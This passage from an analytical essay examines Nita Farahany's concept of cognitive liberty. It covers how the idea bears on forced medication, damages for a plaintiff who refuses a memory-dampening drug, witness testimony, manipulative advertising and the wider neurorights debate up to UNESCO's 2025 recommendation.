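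Sell's case is the best of Farahany's examples, since the government wanted to change how he thought against his will. The Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics had filed a brief supporting his petition. The U.S. Supreme Court discussed a liberty to reject medical treatment rather than a right to cognitive liberty. It relied on *Washington v. Harper* (1990) and *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), which had recognized a constitutional interest in avoiding unwanted antipsychotic drugs.

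The Court's test considers side effects that might make the trial unfair, but the main effect of a successful drug is to change what the defendant believes. Farahany's right to cognitive liberty would count that change against forced treatment even if the drug were perfectly safe and the trial perfectly fair. The right would also apply to a treatment that reached the brain without touching the body. If courts recognized this right, they might require a more serious charge before allowing forced treatment. The concept paper raises the question of when a defendant's cognitive liberty should outweigh society's interest in bringing him to justice, but doesn't answer it.

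The right could also support the government. Severe delusions can make it harder for a person to think freely, and a drug that relieves them might increase his self-determination. Farahany's list includes both self-determination and consent, which can conflict in a case like Sell's, so someone has to decide which matters more.

The *Sell* conditions might be more useful in tort law than the right itself. Under them, a court could reduce a plaintiff's damages only if the treatment she refused was medically appropriate, was unlikely to have serious side effects, and would have helped when less intrusive treatments would not. The jury in *Guzman v. Boeing* could still have faulted Adriana Guzman for not trying a different kind of therapy, but it could have faulted her for refusing antidepressants only if Boeing showed that therapy alone would have failed.

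### A witness who has dulled her memory

The woman in Farahany's emergency room example could tell the police what happened, take propranolol, and later forget part of it. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Farahany asks whether using the woman's statement at his trial would violate that right.

Her 2014 notes suggest it usually would not. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a witness had identified the defendant before trial but could no longer explain the basis for the identification. The Supreme Court found no violation, because the defense had been able to question him about his memory loss. *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) raised some doubt, since the Court wrote that an earlier statement is allowed if the witness is at the trial "to defend or explain it", which a witness who has forgotten everything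 cannot do. But in *United States v. Cookson* (2009), a federal appeals court allowed statements that the witness did not even remember making. Farahany found that most other courts also still followed *Owens*.

So the woman's statement would probably survive a challenge under the Confrontation Clause, as long as she came to court and answered questions. The defense could point out that the witness in *Owens*, unlike her, had not chosen to forget. It might also accuse her of destroying evidence. Kolber warned that memory-dampening drugs could bring a person's right to modify his memories into conflict with society's right to preserve valuable evidence.

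Cognitive liberty would help the woman if prosecutors tried to make her wait until after the trial to take the drug. It doesn't explain *Owens*, because the right to confront witnesses belongs to the defendant. Giving her more freedom to forget could even leave him with less to cross-examine her about.

### One right or several

If a single right to cognitive liberty lay behind all these rules, it should help predict where they stop. It does this fairly well for forced medication, where the person who objects is the one whose mind the government wants to change. It does badly for judges, whose privilege depends on what the courts need, and for passwords. A law against asking employees for their passwords protects both a password that an employee has memorized and one on a note stuck to her monitor, but a right over the contents of one's mind would protect only the memorized one.

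Cognitive liberty, then, gives most of the existing rules a label but does little to explain them. This does only limited damage to Farahany's tort argument, because a right can be a good reason to change the law even if it doesn't explain current law. But she can't cite the judges' privilege as evidence that courts already accept the right she wants plaintiffs to have.

Farahany's later account, in the interview with Grimm, is easier to defend because it divides the right into self-determination, mental privacy and freedom of thought. Freedom of thought is absolute but narrow. It bars others from intercepting, manipulating or punishing a person's thoughts. Refusing a drug falls mainly under self-determination. How much a plaintiff can recover after refusing one therefore depends on how strong the right to self-determination is against a landlord whose only wrong was leaving a door unlocked.

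## From the article to a wider campaign, and how others have used it

Farahany started with privacy, not self-determination. Her 2012 articles concluded that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination probably wouldn't stop the police from reading a suspect's brain. As she told Grimm, nobody had imagined a way to get at people's thoughts that bypassed the people themselves. In one of the articles, "Incriminating Thoughts", she used the term "cognitive liberty", which she believed she had invented. She admitted in a 2023 Carnegie Council podcast that she only came across the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics afterwards.

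### From an American value to a human right

In the 2014 concept paper, Farahany's subject changed from reading minds to changing them. She described the paper as a smaller version of a book she was writing, "On Cognitive Liberty". She thought the courts' trouble with emotional distress was one of several signs of "an implicit value" in the law. On this view, judges already cared about cognitive liberty but had no name for it. By 2019 she was calling it a right, but she still looked for it in American rules such as the judges' privilege.

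Farahany's book, *The Battle for Your Brain*, did not come out until March 2023. She told the Carnegie Council that she wrote a proposal in 2012 but put it aside because brain-sensing devices were not yet common enough to make the problem urgent. In 2018 she saw a presentation by CTRL-labs, which was building neural sensors into a device worn like a watch. When Facebook bought the company a year later, she decided to write the book at once.

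In the book, Farahany proposes cognitive liberty as an international human right. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* quotes her as dividing it into "mental privacy, freedom of thought, and self-determination". The first half of the book is about tracking and decoding brains, and the second is about changing them. The book therefore covers both the mind reading that worried her in 2012 and the pressure to change that worried her in the tort article.

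Her account of existing law changed too. In a passage of the book that Macmillan has put online, she writes that nothing in the Constitution, American statutes or international treaties gives people "even rudimentary sovereignty over their own brains". This is hard to reconcile with her earlier account, in which judges were already protecting a value of this kind. In *Sell* and the cases before it, the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional interest in refusing antipsychotic drugs, which surely gives people at least rudimentary sovereignty over their brains. Her statement is more defensible if it covers only other people's access to brain data, which is the subject of the passage.

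The change also took her further from tort law. A state court could adopt the 2019 argument in its next damages case, but the book's plan depends largely on international bodies such as the UN Human Rights Committee, which do not decide private disputes such as a tenant's claim against a landlord.

### Where manipulation comes in

Farahany wrote the 2019 article to answer a question about people who knowingly turn down a treatment, and none of its headings mentions manipulation or persuasion. The woman in her emergency room example knows what propranolol is for and makes up her own mind about it, whereas a manipulated person may not notice that anyone is trying to change hers. Farahany's 2014 principle that changing someone's brain requires consent would rule out slipping a drug into a drink, but it can't separate good advertisements from bad ones, because hardly anyone consents to an advertisement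 before seeing it. The article doesn't provide a test for manipulation, so she had to work one out for the book.

The book covers neuromarketing, addictive technology, disinformation and advertising aimed at dreams. In neuromarketing, a company records volunteers' brain activity while they view advertisements, then changes the advertisements until it gets the reaction it wants. Marketers do this because they think brain responses are a better guide to preferences than what people report. Only the volunteers agree to this, not the public that sees the finished advertisements. Farahany told the Carnegie Council that neuromarketing doesn't trouble her much. She thinks it differs little from older marketing and generally gives people more of what they want.

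Dream advertising bothers Farahany much more. The brewer Coors worked with a researcher who studied the suggestible state people are in just after waking. Participants saw or heard things that suggested mountains and water, went back to sleep, and reported on waking that they had dreamed of refreshing scenes they associated with Coors. She calls the idea "pretty chilling". She doesn't mind people using the technique on their own traumatic memories, but she can imagine a smartwatch that detects when its wearer is half awake and plays an advertiser's soundscape without permission.

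Farahany told the Carnegie Council that the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw, and that she draws it differently from some other people. In Nautilus' *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?*, she discusses an experiment in which Facebook made some users' feeds more positive or more negative. She says people were offended partly by the lack of consent, but more by the feeling that Facebook was toying with their emotions just to see whether it could make them unhappy. She wants rules against intentional manipulation of the brain that might cause harm. So intention and harm seem to matter most, and consent can make an otherwise objectionable technique acceptable.

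The Coors example doesn't fit this line very well. A person who wakes up wanting a beer is hardly worse off than one who wants a beer after passing a billboard. Targeting a sleeper seems wrong because they can't look away or argue back, whether or not any harm follows. But Farahany accepts that a person watching a carefully tuned advertisement may not notice how it is affecting them either. She rejects a sharp division between the conscious and unconscious mind, so she can't simply say that persuasion addresses one and manipulation the other.

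A year later she told Grimm that society would still have "a hard time drawing the normative lines". Her example was a social media filter that affects teenagers' mental health. Like the airbrushed photographs that magazines have printed for years, it shapes how young people think. To show that the filter is worse, a plaintiff would need data that companies keep to themselves, and Farahany expects trade secrets to cause long delays. Neither she nor Grimm brought up the tort article, although it would matter in such a lawsuit because a platform could argue that a distressed user should have deleted the app or gone to therapy, and so should recover less.

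In the same interview she applied cognitive liberty to AI. She said people are easier to manipulate when they don't know they are dealing with an AI product, so she welcomed the labeling promises AI companies had made to the Biden administration. She also approved of the European rules that led TikTok and Meta to let users switch off recommendation algorithms. She had written in the book that brain decoding was not mind reading, but she changed her mind after researchers used generative AI to reconstruct whole sentences from brain activity. According to Duke Science & Society's *The Cognitive Futures Lab*, her group at Duke now studies AI alongside devices that connect to the brain.

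### A right to erase painful memories

In June 2023 Farahany debated the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel at the Aspen Ideas Festival on Open to Debate's question *Should We Erase Bad Memories?*, which is also the title of the recording. Farahany argued yes, but first changed the question to whether people have a right to erase their bad memories if they want to. She said they do, because nobody else is in a better position to decide how much suffering a person should endure.

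The debate was mainly about decoded neurofeedback. A scanner records the pattern of brain activity when a person recalls a painful memory. The person then plays simple games that reactivate the pattern and link it to something pleasant, without having to relive the event. As Farahany described it, the procedure generally leaves the facts in place and weakens the fear. In 2019 she had written that neuroscience could already erase entire memories, but at Aspen she was more cautious, saying that nothing available could remove a memory completely, the way it happens in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*.

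Farahany's daughter Callista died in 2017 after ten weeks in the hospital, and for years Farahany could not close her eyes without reliving it. When traditional approaches failed, she used neurofeedback with a psychologist's help. She told the audience that she had not betrayed her daughter's memory by choosing to erase the most painful parts of it. Her interest in the legal question began earlier, since the concept paper predates Callista's death by three years.

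Samuel made two arguments that Farahany had considered in the article's introduction, one about the value of overcoming adversity and the other about public outrage. Samuel said that people sometimes come out of a trauma stronger, that many campaigners for gun control have lived through a shooting or lost someone in one, and that survivors of abuse by priests may need their memories years later to bring a lawsuit. Farahany dismissed as paternalistic the claim that adversity teaches valuable lessons, but said much less about outrage and justice.

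Samuel's best argument was about the pressure to erase memories. If doing so became easy, she said, people who preferred to keep theirs might find that nobody had the patience to listen to them any more. Given 45 seconds to reply, Farahany brought up *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*. She said she had worried that courts might treat changing one's memories as part of reasonable mitigation. The right to cognitive liberty "safeguards against that", she said, because changing one's memories "couldn't be a condition of participation in society".

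Farahany's reply clearly favors the plaintiff on whether she has to change her memories. It might be broader than Farahany intended. Earlier in the debate, she had counted exposure therapy and even meditation as techniques for erasing memories. If the right covers every such technique, a plaintiff could refuse all treatment for her distress and still recover in full. It would be unfair to hold Farahany to every word of a 45-second reply, but she didn't mention the defendant who would have to pay. A legal right also does little about Samuel's impatient friends, because people can't sue their friends for being tired of listening.

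### What other scholars take from the article

In *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, Lawrence cites pages 98–110 of Farahany's article, from her definition of cognitive liberty to the end. He lists it among works arguing that new technology calls for explicit legal protection of the mind. He says in his note that she introduces and defines the right, then applies it to different parts of law. He uses the article as a source for the right and doesn't discuss whether she is correct about damages.

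Lawrence's complaint is that scholars in general, not Farahany in particular, have worked hard on what cognitive liberty protects but given little attention to when the government may override it. He thinks this makes judges less likely to accept the right at all. If a patient claims a right to use the psychedelic drug MDMA in mental health treatment, for example, the judge will want the patient's lawyer to explain whether everyone would then have a right to take any drug for any reason.

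Lawrence looks for one in interests that courts already recognize: children's physical and psychological well-being, public health, the prevention of addiction, the privacy of the home, and public safety. He doesn't claim that any of them would always defeat cognitive liberty. He also leaves hard questions open, such as whether the state may protect vulnerable adults as it protects children, and whether its interest in preventing addiction extends beyond drugs to other products.

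He also warns of a "cognitive Lochnerism". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as a violation of freedom of contract, and lawyers still use the name for decisions that invoke a liberty to protect businesses from regulation. The warning applies to Farahany's campaign because she wants to protect people from addictive technology, and a right without clear limits might help the companies she worries about. If a legislature banned autoplay videos, for example, a platform could argue that the ban interferes with its users' right to direct their own mental experiences.

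Farahany has given part of an answer. She told the Carnegie Council that self-determination "gives way to strong-enough societal interest", but didn't explain how strong that interest must be. She is more specific about mental privacy in Duke Law Magazine's *Proposing a right to cognitive liberty*, where she says that anyone who wants access to brain data should need a genuine legal exception, limited to a specific purpose and justified in light of how much it intrudes on the person.

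Lawrence's list doesn't help much with the tort question. Public health comes closest, since society benefits when people recover from PTSD. But the Supreme Court upheld compulsory vaccination in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) because a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and PTSD isn't contagious. A careless landlord objects on different grounds, that he has to pay for someone else's decision.

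Responses to Farahany's tort argument are hard to find. One likely reason is that no drug case has yet required courts to answer the question as she framed it. Another is that she has focused since 2019 on brain data and technology companies.

### Whether the law needs new rights

Some campaigners want to add new human rights for the brain. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, supports five, including rights to mental privacy, mental identity and free will. He helped write a provision on brain data into Chile's constitution. Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* that Farahany also thinks new rights are necessary.

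In 2023 Farahany told the Carnegie Council that her plan "does not require the recognition of brand-new rights". Under this plan, the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees a major treaty on civil and political rights, could issue a general comment saying that existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination cover the brain. When the interviewer suggested that people would see these as new rights anyway, she conceded that declaring a right to cognitive liberty would be new.

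Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, thinks asking for new rights is a mistake. She told Spichak that it implies the existing ones don't apply, which gives offenders "a kind of a free pass". She said lawyers should first test the existing rights in court. The UN Human Rights Office also wants to concentrate on applying current standards. Marcello Ienca, a professor who studies the ethics of AI and neuroscience, told Spichak that he was agnostic about whether to reinterpret old rights or create new ones. Bublitz defends cognitive liberty but has accused the neurorights campaign of "rights inflationism".

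Both camps can cite an August 2023 ruling in which Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells brain-sensing headsets, to erase data it had collected from a former senator. Farahany described the ruling to Grimm as the first case on the subject and stressed that the company should have obtained his explicit consent. But according to Spichak, two Chilean law professors argued that the new constitutional provision was irrelevant because ordinary data protection law already covered the matter. If they are right, the case supports Alegre's approach at least as well as Yuste's.

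Moore (2021), in *Freedom of Thought at the Ethical Frontier of Law & Science*, explains why the existing right to freedom of thought has so little content. Lawmakers long assumed that only censorship could interfere with thought, so protecting free expression seemed enough. Moore argues that courts can now give freedom of thought its own meaning without a constitutional amendment, and applies this argument to brain implants for depression, drugs that enhance healthy minds, and soldiers connected to computers.

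Despite the argument about new rights, Alegre and Farahany hold similar views on freedom of thought. Prospect summarizes Alegre's view as a right to keep thoughts private, to form them free from manipulation, and never to be penalized for them. Farahany's version similarly bars interception, manipulation and punishment. She goes further on self-determination. She told Nautilus that international law has long recognized it as a collective right of peoples and nations, and that she wants to make it an individual right. A plaintiff who refuses a memory drug relies mainly on this individual right, so the plaintiff's claim has the least support in existing human rights law.

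In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, an international standard that Farahany helped write. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that she and the neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss led the expert group that drafted it, and that more than 8,000 people and organizations contributed to the consultations. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes it as guidance for governments, researchers and companies on how to honor fundamental human rights when developing and using the technology. It is not legally binding, so an American judge deciding whether to reduce a plaintiff's damages could ignore it.
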